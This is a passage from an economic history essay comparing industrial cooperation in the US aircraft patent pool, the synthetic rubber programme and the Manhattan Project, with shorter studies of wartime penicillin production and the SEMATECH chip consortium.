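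The operators started the B Reactor in late September 1944. Its power rose, then fell over several hours until the chain reaction stopped. Later the reactor restarted without any repair. Wheeler and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor in Chicago, traced the shutdown to xenon-135, a gas that forms as one of the by-products of fission decays. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, but half of it decays in about nine hours, so the reaction could resume once enough had decayed. Loading the extra tubes with uranium provided enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and Hanford shipped its first plutonium in February 1945.

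Wheeler was a physicist, and all three parties had recorded the danger of poisoning a year before it happened, so the common account of engineers triumphing over physicists is misleading. The partnership worked because the scientists could identify the risk and DuPont was willing to spend the government's money on a margin against it.

### The search for the K-25 barrier

K-25 depended on a material that nobody could yet make when the army ordered the plant. Uranium and fluorine form a gas, uranium hexafluoride, that passes through tiny holes in a barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 have a mass of 349 units and those containing uranium-238 have a mass of 352. Lighter molecules move slightly faster. With a perfect barrier, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 increases at each stage by a factor of

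√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043.

In gaseous diffusion, even a perfect stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a per cent. Going from 0.7 per cent uranium-235 to 90 per cent means multiplying that ratio by about 1,250, which would take nearly 1,700 perfect stages in a row. Real barriers are less efficient, and K-25 had about 3,000 stages and hundreds of miles of pipes. The barrier needed millions of holes of nearly the same size and had to withstand pressure and a corrosive gas. A factory also had to be able to produce it in huge quantities.

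The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created Kellex to design the plant. Percival Keith, who headed Kellex, recruited specialists in valves, compressors, seals and power plants, and by 1944 it had nearly 3,700 employees. Kellex was the closest the project came to bringing people from many companies into one industrial team, although the firms that made the equipment remained separate.

In early 1943 researchers at Columbia, working with the chemist Edward Adler and an interior decorator named Edward Norris, developed a promising nickel barrier. Groves ordered a factory at Decatur, Illinois, to make it in quantity. But the material was brittle and its quality varied. Clarence Johnson, who directed experiments at Kellex, developed a better barrier that used some of the same ideas, and by November 1943 Kellex wanted to make that one instead.

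The Decatur factory was already producing the earlier type of barrier when Kellex proposed stripping out the equipment and starting again. Harold Urey, who led the Columbia research, opposed the change, but Groves approved it. According to the museum's *Corporate Partners*, K-25 was one-third complete before Kellex had a suitable barrier. Keith also replaced the barrier's flat sheets with tubes, a decision he discussed in *Percival Keith’s Interview* and considered essential to finishing the plant.

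Public money made this reversal easier. A company that had paid for the Decatur factory itself would have had a strong reason to defend the old barrier. Groves could write off the equipment and give the factory a new task because the government bore the loss.

British scientists who reviewed the project doubted that American manufacturers could deliver on time. Nichols remembered three days of meetings in New York at which the British argued that the compressors would not be ready before 1947. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific leaders, took the physicist James Chadwick aside and told him not to judge what Allis-Chalmers could make. The Americans wanted British advice on the mathematics and the control of the plant. Allis-Chalmers delivered the compressors in time for K-25 to begin operating in early 1945.

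### Who was allowed to know what

Compartmentalisation, the army's need-to-know rule, made it hard for most contractors to learn from one another. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the army applied the rule to factories. Managers divided blueprints so few people could see the whole design. Equipment orders required manufacturers to make and assemble an item in different places. Plants bought the same raw material from several suppliers so nobody could guess its use from the quantity.

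Some machine shops received uranium under the name "special metal", and the army did not always tell them about its hazards. The University of Chicago's subcontractors had to agree to the conditions of a main contract that they were not allowed to read. Under a separate clause, those conditions could not add to their financial obligations.

At Y-12, the army gave operators a false explanation of their work and classified that explanation to make it more convincing. In one version, they were making a catalyst to extend the range of bombers. Most of the operators were young women with little formal education, and Nichols recalled that they produced more uranium than the scientists who had first run the equipment. When a needle moved, an operator turned the knob as she had learned, while a scientist was more likely to wonder why it had moved and start adjusting other things. Nichols told this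 story twenty years later, but it shows why a manager might think routine production did not require understanding the whole process.

Development work required laboratories to share information, and the army allowed this through specific channels. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos could share only information that would help both laboratories. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and the timing of various parts of the project. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago. Groves or Nichols could permit other exchanges when needed.

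Oak Ridge and Los Alamos also had to stay in contact about uranium. The plants could make it 80, 90 or 95 per cent pure, and only the bomb designers could tell how much the extra purity mattered. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let scientists discuss one another's work much more freely than the army wanted.

Manufacturing secrets stayed within a smaller group. Nichols showed the K-25 pump seals to Ernest Lawrence, who led the California research, but saw no reason to show them to Oppenheimer. In 1949 Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of Britain's own diffusion plant, told Nichols that British physicists had returned from America knowing how well the seals and barriers performed, but could not describe how to make them. Hinton wished the Americans had let in a few engineers.

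Scientists complained about the restrictions throughout the war. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, one of the first scientists to propose a bomb, told Congress that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because it kept people from realising that they could make enough uranium-235. His estimate is impossible to check, but he seems to have meant a period before the army took over, since by November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended a vigorous investigation.

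Groves argued that the rule made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own jobs. Nichols thought a good scientist would spend about half his time keeping up with the field without it. But the army had approved the 1943 memorandum, in which it agreed that extreme secrecy had harmed the "speed, quality and assurance of performance" of the plutonium work and would continue to do so. This admission is better evidence of harm than Szilard's estimate, because the army had reason to defend its own policy.

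### What it cost to try several routes

The government did not know which method would work, so it paid for several at once. It dropped one early candidate, the centrifuge, but built Y-12, K-25 and Hanford at full scale. In 1944 it added a smaller plant at Oak Ridge that used thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes using a difference in temperature. DuPont also built plants for heavy water, an alternative to the graphite in the reactors.

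| Plant | Approximate cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|
| **K-25** | $512 million |
| **Y-12** | $478 million |
| **Hanford** | $390 million |
| **Heavy-water plants** | $27 million |
| **Thermal diffusion plant** | $16 million |

The whole project had cost about $1.9 billion by then, and K-25, Y-12 and Hanford accounted for nearly three-quarters of it. Hanford's cost was very close to DuPont's estimate of $374 million for construction and the first year of operation. The project's workforce reached about 125,000 in mid-1944, most of them construction workers.

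When DuPont signed its contract in December 1942, nobody could have known that plutonium would succeed. If the government had known, it could have skipped the three uranium plants and saved about $1 billion. Two of the uranium plants also had serious trouble. Y-12's first magnets failed because of dirt and rust in their cooling oil, and K-25 still lacked a barrier a year after DuPont signed.

According to Nichols, the army did not ask at the start for enough money to complete the project, but kept enough on hand to cover its commitments and the cost of closing everything down. This limited its risk, because it could have abandoned a route without leaving contractors unpaid.

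The uranium plants were also more useful together than as alternatives. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before it went to Y-12, which would let Y-12 produce more. By 1945 the thermal diffusion plant and K-25 were both supplying partly enriched uranium for Y-12 to enrich further. Together the three plants produced enough for the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bomb it dropped on Nagasaki three days later used plutonium from Hanford.

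## What became of the shared patents, plants and staff afterwards?

All three programmes continued after their wars ended. The aircraft makers kept their patent pool until 1975, the government owned most of its synthetic rubber plants until 1955, and contractors still run laboratories that began in the Manhattan Project. Firms were already thinking about peacetime during the wars, and this affected what they were willing to share.

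### British aircraft and the Wright patent

After the armistice the aircraft makers could still use one another's patents, but they had very few customers. Within weeks the government cancelled contracts worth $75 million. Britain had thousands of surplus military aircraft, and *An Industry Worth Protecting?* (Seyer 2022) describes a concerted effort to sell them in the United States. Over sixteen days in May 1920, exporters invoiced 81 aircraft for shipment across the Atlantic.

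The Manufacturers Aircraft Association asked Congress to restrict the imports, arguing that national defence required a domestic industry. A House committee approved a bill, but it became caught up in party disputes over tariffs and accusations of wartime corruption, and Congress never passed it.

In 1919 Curtiss, one of the patent owners, sued a company that was selling surplus trainers built in Canada to a Curtiss design. Twelve of the thirteen patents in the case belonged to the pool. Curtiss lost, because in 1916 it had sold Britain the right to build the aircraft.

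Wright Aeronautical, the successor to Wright-Martin, did better with the 1906 patent, which had three years left. In May 1920 it sued the Interallied Aircraft Corporation, which sold British Avro trainers, and demanded four times the cost of the aircraft sold. Interallied settled in June and agreed to let Wright inspect its premises and books at any time. Wright also sued the British firm Handley Page, the selling agent for the surplus, and the American importer Aerial Transport. A judge refused a preliminary injunction against Aerial Transport in September, so the patent was not a complete barrier, but Seyer concludes that it gave the industry the protection that Congress would not. Members could still use the patent against importers because the 1917 agreement only stopped them from using it against one another.

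The request for protection also revived the accusation that the pool was a trust. A congressional committee investigated the pool in 1924 and cleared it. James Martin, one of the pool's chief accusers, brought an antitrust suit, which failed. By 1935 the association had counted at least twenty investigations. A federal commission that year called the agreement "the very antithesis of monopoly", according to Bittlingmayer.

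### The pool in peacetime

On 31 December 1928 the members signed an amended agreement that lasted until the pool ended. It kept the shared licences and the arbitration over royalties. The members later changed its coverage to include winged missiles and exclude new materials such as plastics.

Royalties on later inventions came to only $360,000 by 1933, compared with the $4 million paid on the Wright and Curtiss patents. It is surprising that the Wright side reached its $2 million limit, because wartime production would have left it slightly short even at the original royalty rate. The members had halved that rate in April 1918, and production was low from the end of the war until the patent expired in 1923. Royalties the government paid on aircraft built outside the association may partly explain how the Wright side reached the limit.

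After 1933 the members paid the association only a 0.25 per cent charge to cover its running costs, and they halved the charge in 1935. The pool attracted little attention for the next few decades. On 29 March 1972, the Department of Justice (1972) announced an antitrust suit against the association and 20 present and former members, including Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas.

The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), alleged that the members had agreed not to compete in research. The eight largest aircraft firms, which did 88 per cent of the industry's work in 1966, all belonged to the pool. Donald Baker of the Justice Department described the arrangement in 1973 as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". A company that invented a better wing could not keep it from its competitors,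 even those that had invented nothing themselves.

The government also objected to how the members bought patents from outsiders. No member could acquire rights on terms that kept the others from getting them too. An independent inventor therefore could not offer Boeing an advantage over Lockheed, so neither company had much reason to outbid the other. The Department of Justice admitted that it did not know how much money was involved.

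### Did the pool discourage invention?

Bittlingmayer doubts that the patent pool did much harm. He counted 1,548 new American aerospace patents from 1968 to 1972, and only 121 of them (7.8 per cent) were in the pool. Even in the narrow categories where the pool was strongest, it held only about a third of the patents (9 of 26 for helicopters, for example). Nearly all the others belonged to foreign companies, independent inventors or the federal government.

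These figures show that the pool did not control aerospace invention, but they don't disprove the charge that it made members less inventive. Its members built most American aircraft, yet they added only 303 patents of all kinds in five years, or about three a year for each company the government sued. The pool may have weakened their reason to invent, or they may have kept inventing but seen little point in patenting things that their competitors could use for free.

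His evidence on competition is stronger. Douglas had built none of the American airline fleet in 1932, 93 per cent of it in 1944 and 27 per cent in 1965. Boeing's share in the same years was 19 per cent, less than 1 per cent and 36 per cent. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, airliners' cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour to over 500, and the cost of flying a seat one mile fell from more than 4 cents to less than 1.5 cents. Some of this progress came from engines, which were outside the pool. But the members were clearly competing hard to design better aircraft, and a licence to use a patent did not give a company the know-how to build a better airliner. Glenn Curtiss had made a similar point before the war, writing that perhaps "the best plan is to let the patents go, and go after the business".

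Research on other pools gives more support to the government. Lampe and Moser's *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2011) studied 20 industries in which firms formed pools between 1930 and 1938, and found that patenting declined substantially afterwards. Again, fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions. The aircraft pool was also older, and its free licences and strict arbitration may have made patents less valuable than in other pools.

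The years just after 1917 are even harder to interpret. A decline in patenting would fit Katznelson and Howells's argument that the government paid the firms too little for their technology. But the war soon ended and American aircraft output collapsed, so the companies would have had less money for research even without the patent pool.

The case never produced a ruling on these questions, because the companies accepted a consent decree. The *Supplementary Order* (1975) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dates the final judgment to 12 November 1975. The decree ended the pool and the association. One of the Justice Department's rules at the time barred patent owners from requiring licensees to hand over their later patents, which is roughly what the aircraft makers had required of one another. By 1984 the department had repudiated those rules.

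### Rubber research while the companies waited

The aircraft agreement had no end date, so members gained nothing by holding back inventions until the agreement expired. The rubber companies, by contrast, knew that the government would eventually sell its plants.

By the end of the war the government had a large synthetic rubber industry to sell, though it had grown more slowly than planned. In 1943, the year for which the government had most feared a shortage, the plants made 181,470 tons of GR-S instead of the intended 450,000, according to Solo. By 1945 they were producing enough butadiene for more than 700,000 tons of GR-S a year. A government committee proposed selling the main plants in 1946, but too few companies wanted them.

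The companies were more eager to stop sharing, and they pressed for it over Rubber Reserve's resistance. Congress ended the exchange of information on GR-S in 1946. The exchange on styrene ended in 1948, and those on butadiene and butyl in 1952. Solo presumes that the companies wanted to build up their own patents and know-how before the sale.

Rubber Reserve tried to replace the exchanges with research contracts. It paid for a company's research in a broad field, and all the operators of government plants could use the results. Solo thinks this left companies plenty of room for private research they did not disclose. For GR-S, there was probably less room than he suggests. According to the Steelman report of 1950, which he reprints, from the end of March 1949 every company running a GR-S plant had to share whatever it discovered about general-purpose rubber, even if it had paid for the work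 itself. A company could more easily keep its work private in the three years before that, or in fields the contracts did not cover.

The contracts also gave companies little reason to pursue good ideas. By mid-1952 the government had spent almost $41 million on rubber research, but Solo traces the two main improvements of the period to companies without research contracts.

One was cold rubber, a form of GR-S made at a lower temperature, which wore better in tyres. Before the war Goodrich had nine patents on a way to make it, all of which it put into the pool. During the war it suggested using the process, but refrigeration machinery was too scarce. Its researchers told Solo that they lost interest after the war because their government contract would not have let the company profit from the work. Phillips Petroleum had no such contract and hoped to enter the rubber business. It developed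 a working process from German research that American teams had brought home after the war. The government adopted cold rubber in 1949.

The other improvement was to add cheap oil to a tougher form of GR-S, which made a better tread for perhaps 20 per cent less. Emmet Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, had the idea, but his managers were not interested, so he took it to General Tire. General Tire ran a government plant, but would have had to disclose the process if it had used it there. Instead it worked with Polymer, a company owned by the Canadian government, and they brought out the new rubber in 1951. General Tire then tried to sell the process to the American government without revealing how it worked. Officials guessed the method and paid another tyre maker to develop a rival version.

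This is better evidence than Solo's presumption about the exchanges, because it shows a company taking an invention abroad to avoid sharing it. But two inventions are a small sample, and the government programme contributed to cold rubber, since Phillips started from research reports that officials had circulated to the whole industry.

The government had also been paying for research into a synthetic substitute for natural rubber that would work in heavy truck and aircraft tyres. Six months after it sold the plants, Goodyear, Goodrich and Firestone each announced that they had made one. Solo attributes this to the prospect of owning the patents. But the firms can hardly have done all the work in six months, so some of it must have been under way while the government still owned the plants.

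### Who bought the plants

President Truman's administration planned to sell the plants to a wider group of companies. The Steelman report proposed limiting how much capacity one company could buy and giving small firms easier terms. The Korean War interrupted the plan, and the Eisenhower administration dropped most of the safeguards. Congress authorised the sale in August 1953, and 35 prospective buyers came forward. In January 1955 a three-member commission recommended the sales.

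| Plants | Bids | Successful bidders |
|---|---|---|
| **GR-S** | One for each plant, except two for the Los Angeles plant | The tyre and rubber companies that had been running them, but a Shell subsidiary in Los Angeles |
| **Butadiene** | Some competition, mostly from chemical companies | Companies connected with the previous operator, with one exception |
| **Butyl** | Only from Standard Oil of New Jersey and its affiliates | Standard and its affiliates |

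The commission estimated that the total price was about 99 per cent of the plants' replacement cost, after allowing for age and obsolescence. The bidding did little to test that estimate. When the commission rejected General Tire's bid for a GR-S plant as too low, no other operator made an offer. Solo raises the possibility that the companies had agreed not to bid against one another, but he has no direct evidence of this. In 1957 Firestone bought the government's rubber-testing laboratories in Akron for about $760,000, though they had cost a little over $2 million to build.

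Solo blames patents for much of the lack of interest. Before the sale, Standard listed 272 patents it might enforce against buyers, 163 of them on butyl. Phillips announced that it would charge royalties for private use of a butadiene plant it had designed at public expense, and it also claimed trade secrets in the plant. The government gave bidders a thick brochure of patent agreements but declined to interpret them.

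Patents probably discouraged outsiders, but they can't be the whole explanation. The Steelman report had concluded that the government could give buyers of GR-S plants all the patent rights then in use, free of royalties. It could not do this for butadiene plants. Yet the outsiders bid for butadiene plants and, except for Shell, ignored the GR-S plants. Chemical companies had other uses for butadiene, whereas a new owner of a GR-S plant would have had to sell most of its rubber to tyre makers that now owned plants themselves.

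The sale left most of the industry with the companies that had run it during the war, and Standard and its licensees controlled butyl. Canada's government could not find a buyer for its one large rubber complex, so it set up Polymer to run the complex as an independent business. By 1951 Polymer had taken over all operations from private contractors, and it later paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. Solo thought the United States could have run some of its plants as independent businesses too and gradually sold shares in them, so that a buyer would not have needed to know how to make rubber.

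### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

The bomb project had no comparable sale. Congress kept the plants in public ownership through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took them over from the army on 1 January 1947. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. A contractor therefore could not expect to buy the plant it was running, and it gained less from building its own patents into the design than a rubber company did.

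Congress also went further with patents than it had in the other two programmes. It prohibited new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. For peaceful uses of atomic energy, the commission could require a patent owner to license others at a reasonable royalty. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence and to patent methods of producing fissionable material, but it kept the ban on patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

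DuPont left Hanford on 1 September 1946, as it had intended from the start. It had taken the work for a one-dollar fee and given up the rights to new inventions, so it had little to protect when it left. Its staff had gained experience of running a very large technical project. Crawford Greenewalt, who had passed the physicists' results to DuPont's engineers, became the company's president in 1948. DuPont returned to weapons work in 1950, when the government asked it to build and run new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a dollar.

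General Electric, which took over Hanford, hoped instead to build a business in atomic power. During the war it had tried to keep the rights to some of its inventions. It accepted Hanford after the government agreed to fund an atomic power laboratory near the company's base in Schenectady, New York. Westinghouse also ran a government reactor laboratory, where it developed reactors for submarines. The two companies became the leading American suppliers of nuclear power stations. Solo asked in his study whether the experience with rubber was relevant to the commission's policy on industry. In both rubber and atomic power, the government had paid companies to learn a new technology, and those companies were well placed when a private market opened.

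The universities also stayed. The University of Chicago's wartime laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory in 1946, and the university still manages it through a subsidiary. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and still belongs to the partnership that runs it. The government owns both laboratories, but the contractors employ most of the staff.

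## Which conditions made firms cooperate, and which made cooperation productive?

The reasons firms joined a programme may have little to do with how well it worked, since firms agreed to cooperate in all three programmes but the results differed. The aircraft makers formed their patent pool seven months after Wright-Martin demanded its royalty, but by the end of 1918 they had built less than a quarter of the combat aircraft planned. Standard Oil and the tyre makers signed their agreement twelve days after Pearl Harbor, but in 1943 the rubber plants made only 40 per cent of the GR-S the government wanted. Within weeks of learning what the work was, DuPont agreed to make plutonium, and it delivered the plutonium before the war ended.

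### Eight conditions in three programmes

| Possible condition | Aircraft | Synthetic rubber | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dominant buyer** | Yes | Yes, for what the plants made | Yes |
| **A credible threat** | Condemnation of patents | Antitrust prosecution, and a shortage of raw material | None of importance |
| **Costs and liabilities borne by the state** | Some | Nearly all the costs | All the costs, and almost all DuPont's liability |
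| **Protection from antitrust suits** | A favourable opinion, three months after signing | Encouragement from the Justice Department | Hardly needed, since rivals exchanged little |
| **Few firms with complementary skills** | Few firms at first, with similar skills | Complementary between industries, similar within them | Yes |
| **A measurable target** | Yes, but the designs kept changing | Yes, with a single recipe | Yes |
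| **An expected end, with rights settled beforehand** | Rights settled, but no end date | An end expected, but rights only partly settled | Largely |
| **Technical competence in the directing body** | Little | Little | Considerable |

In all three programmes, the government was the main buyer and had a target quantity. Both conditions may have been necessary, but they can't explain why aircraft production fell so far short, because the aircraft programme had them too.

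The best evidence on why firms joined comes from those that at first failed to agree and later did. Standard's plans of early 1940 failed, but in December 1941 much the same firms, holding much the same patents, signed an agreement. The association that aircraft makers founded in February 1917 did not address the patent problem, but the one they founded in July solved it. Between the two attempts in each case, an emergency began and the government put pressure on a patent owner. In rubber, the government also offered to pay for the plants. These changes came so close together that nobody can say which of them led the firms to agree.

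Fear of antitrust law had apparently helped to stop earlier private deals in both industries: the merger of Wright and Curtiss, and Standard's joint rubber company. Official approval probably reassured the firms even when it had no legal force, since the aircraft makers signed before the Justice Department had ruled on their pool. In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson made the approval more explicit by announcing that the government would not prosecute industry committees approved by the Office of Production Management, which was organising defence production. *Time* explained that many manufacturers had been afraid of Thurman Arnold, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

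A firm will join a programme if it expects to do better inside it than outside. A large order makes joining more attractive, an indemnity makes it less risky, and a threat makes refusing worse, so a government that uses more of one can use less of another. The US government relied mainly on a threat with Wright-Martin and on an indemnity with DuPont. Threats work best against the owner of something that already exists, such as a patent.

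In the aircraft programme, trainers and combat aircraft had the same patent pool, buyer and antitrust position, but only the trainers, which Curtiss already knew how to build, came close to their production target. Know-how and a settled design therefore seem to have mattered more for production than clearing the patents.

Firms could sometimes supply the know-how that the directing body lacked. Rubber Reserve could not judge the processes it was paying for, but the oil and tyre companies knew enough to build working plants without much guidance. In the aircraft programme, officials who knew little about design directed manufacturers who had never built a modern fighter, so nobody could correct the officials' mistakes. The Manhattan Project had scientists and engineers who could challenge one another, and a general who could settle their disagreements.

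Rights and end dates mattered mainly after the war, when the rubber companies became reluctant to share and DuPont left, having no rights in new inventions to protect. There is little sign that either arrangement changed wartime output.

The two programmes with government-owned plants eventually delivered on a large scale, but they also had more time than the aircraft makers, so public capital may not have been decisive. The armistice came less than sixteen months after the aircraft makers founded their association. Sixteen months after the Buna S agreement, in April 1943, the rubber programme was early in a year of large shortfalls, and sixteen months after DuPont signed its contract, Hanford had not started a reactor. If the Second World War had ended that soon, both programmes might now look like failures.

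*The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* draws a similar contrast between two government agencies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development started work a year and a half before the United States entered the Second World War, while the War Industries Board started only months after the country entered the First World War, a much shorter war. The Office of Scientific Research and Development also had contracting power and many more laboratories, so it is hard to attribute its better record to any one advantage.

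### Three remembered cases

Three cases are too few to show which of the eight conditions made firms cooperate, or which made their cooperation productive. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. All three programmes also took place in wartime under the same government, so they give no direct evidence about what firms would do in peacetime.

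People also remember these programmes because something famous came of them or because the patent dispute made a good story, so less famous agreements might give a different picture. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave firms immunity from antitrust law for voluntary agreements that the government requested. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), the government approved 30 of them within a year, including agreements with makers of tanks, artillery shells and army trucks. Cooperation is easier than the three famous cases suggest if most of these agreements succeeded, and harder if most achieved nothing. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a weaker protection, under which firms that are sued have to prove that they acted in good faith.

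Policymakers tend to look for lessons in the successes. Samuelson (1976), in *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955*, studied the rubber programme for guidance on energy technology. Garrison (2021), in *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren’t a barrier to scaling-up*, used wartime penicillin to argue for sharing Covid-19 vaccine know-how. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* found that few people had systematically evaluated federal policy on joint research, and that no single approach suited all joint research projects.

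Comparing countries would help answer these questions. The historian R. J. Overy argued that the United States and Britain mobilised their industries better than the other main combatants because they brought civilian managers into weapons development and respected firms' self-interest. But the combatants also differed in wealth, raw materials and how much bombing their factories suffered.

Two other American programmes operated under different conditions. In the penicillin programme, about twenty firms made the same product. SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, operated in peacetime. Both are also well remembered, so including them reduces the selection problem but does not remove it.

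### Penicillin: many firms and one product

Penicillin is an antibiotic that certain moulds produce. Alexander Fleming discovered its effect on bacteria in London in 1928, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had isolated it and shown that it worked in patients. Two of the team, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took their moulds and knowledge to the United States that year because Britain could not easily mass-produce the drug.

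A lack of know-how held back penicillin manufacturers more than patents did. Cullen (1944), in *Penicillin*, recalled that in the early days two manufacturers could start with the same mould culture and one would produce penicillin while the other failed, for no reason anyone could explain. The Oxford team had chosen not to seek patents, apparently for ethical reasons. American government laboratories improved the fermentation, and their policy was reportedly to license any methods they patented to anyone, free of charge.

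Antitrust law was a concern here too. According to Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 22. ‘America First’*, the government allowed companies to work together after the United States entered the war. Merck and Squibb began cooperating in February 1942. Pfizer hesitated, then joined them in September.

The War Production Board, which directed American war industry, then widened the programme. It considered 175 possible producers and chose about twenty based on their experience with penicillin or fermentation, trained staff and suitable facilities. The army helped them obtain equipment, and a government research office worked on bottlenecks. The board passed on what government laboratories had learned and asked the firms to share their discoveries with one another.

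Albert Elder, who ran the programme, thought that a single producer might find an improvement large enough to meet the whole need if every plant adopted it. Suppose one of twenty equal plants finds a way to double its yield. Total output rises by 5 per cent if it keeps the method to itself, and doubles if all twenty adopt it. The more plants make the same product, the more a country gains from sharing, but the inventor also has more reason to refuse because it gives up an advantage over more competitors.

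Accounts differ on how freely the firms shared. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history, describes an "unprecedented free exchange of technical information". Garrison, relying on the historian Peter Neushul, reports that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything, although productive moulds and techniques did reach all the firms. Garrison's account is probably closer to the truth, because Garrison was arguing for more sharing and had no reason to exaggerate the companies' resistance. The three firms had begun early and were among the largest, so their reluctance fits Bittlingmayer's reasoning about patent pools, in which the firms with the most to teach gain least from a free exchange.

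It is also uncertain how voluntary the arrangement was. Garrison writes that the board "asked" firms to share their know-how. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* says the government forced companies to license their penicillin patents to it. Both accounts can be true, because compulsion works better for patents than for know-how.

The British and American governments also tried to settle the rights to synthetic penicillin before it had been invented. Many chemists expected synthesis to succeed, which might have given one company a monopoly. The two governments negotiated an agreement under which they and Merck would have free use of all the relevant patents for any purpose. Firms that had contributed less would have free use only of publicly owned patents, and for fewer purposes. No commercial synthesis arrived in time, so the agreement was never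 needed. The expectation of synthetic penicillin may still have helped cooperation, because a company that thought fermentation would soon be obsolete had less reason to guard its fermentation methods.

The firms were making about 100 billion units a month by June 1944 and 650 billion a month by June 1945. Cullen gives the minimum daily dose as about 100,000 units, so monthly output rose from roughly a million days of treatment to 6.5 million. The armed forces and the Allies took nearly all of it in 1944.

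This success weakens the idea that cooperation requires a small number of firms with complementary skills, since about twenty direct competitors took part, though officials had chosen them for their competence. It supports the view that a technically capable government, a dominant buyer and a single product that every firm was trying to make all matter. It does not show how much of the increase came from sharing, because new plants and better moulds would have raised output anyway and there was no group of producers outside the exchange to compare with. The sharing ended with the war, and companies began accumulating patents on production methods, much as the rubber companies did.

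### SEMATECH: a consortium in peacetime

In the mid-1980s American chip makers were losing their market to Japanese competitors. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that American plants got 80 to 90 per cent of their silicon wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 per cent. In 1987 American companies responded by forming SEMATECH to improve manufacturing. It soon had fourteen members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments.

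The government offered these companies money and legal protection, though it was not threatening them and was not their main customer. The Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's annual budget of roughly $200 million, and federal support eventually totaled about $850 million. A 1984 law had relaxed the antitrust rules for joint research, which Moore said let companies discuss problems they had previously avoided mentioning to one another. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion, doubted that the companies would have formed the consortium without the government, even if antitrust law had not stood in the way.

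According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow 1996), each member of SEMATECH paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years. The minimum kept members from paying almost nothing and relying on the others, but it also kept small firms out. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, so it did not compete with its members.

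The companies kept their most valuable knowledge to themselves. SEMATECH first planned to build an experimental factory around one memory-chip process from IBM and another from AT&T. Moore said this "did not work well", partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology and others expected joint research on manufacturing. *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that members spent far more on their own manufacturing research than SEMATECH did and would not commit their best engineers. Six members spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, about eleven times the consortium's usual budget.

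GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, gives a more favorable account of the lent staff. The members' technical representatives rated their quality as high or very high, but they were judging their own companies' employees, and even good engineers may not have been their companies' best. GAO also found that members were sharing what it called "precompetitive" information about processes and equipment. In many cases, they discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

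SEMATECH changed direction in 1989, after an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The consortium moved money from its own factory to companies that made chip-making machines, and by 1991 it was spending about half its budget outside the consortium. A better machine could help every member without any of them revealing how it made chips. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing advanced processes to give grants to equipment makers. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman concluded in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (1994) that the original aims had proved hard to achieve.

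The goal was to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected the industry only to match Japan in equipment capability and to keep paying more to make each chip. American companies did recover market share, but Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

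### What the consortium did to research spending

SEMATECH is the only one of these programmes with a comparison group, because many chip companies never joined. Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, six of which were members at some point. They estimated how each company's research spending, as a share of sales, changed with membership, allowing for its own usual level, its age and conditions in each year.

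If firms joined SEMATECH to commit one another to research that would benefit the whole industry, their total research spending should have risen. If they joined to avoid paying separately for the same work, it should have fallen. Most estimates showed a fall of between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. Based on a fall of 1.4 points, members spent an estimated $300 million or so a year less than they would have without SEMATECH. This reduced the industry's research spending by about 9 per cent.

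Their model shows how a fall could be good news. Let θ be the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar spent at SEMATECH. Suppose fourteen equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches the money. SEMATECH then spends 28 per cent of one member's sales. Each member can cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales and know as much as before. After dues, its total spending falls by

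(28θ − 1) per cent of sales.

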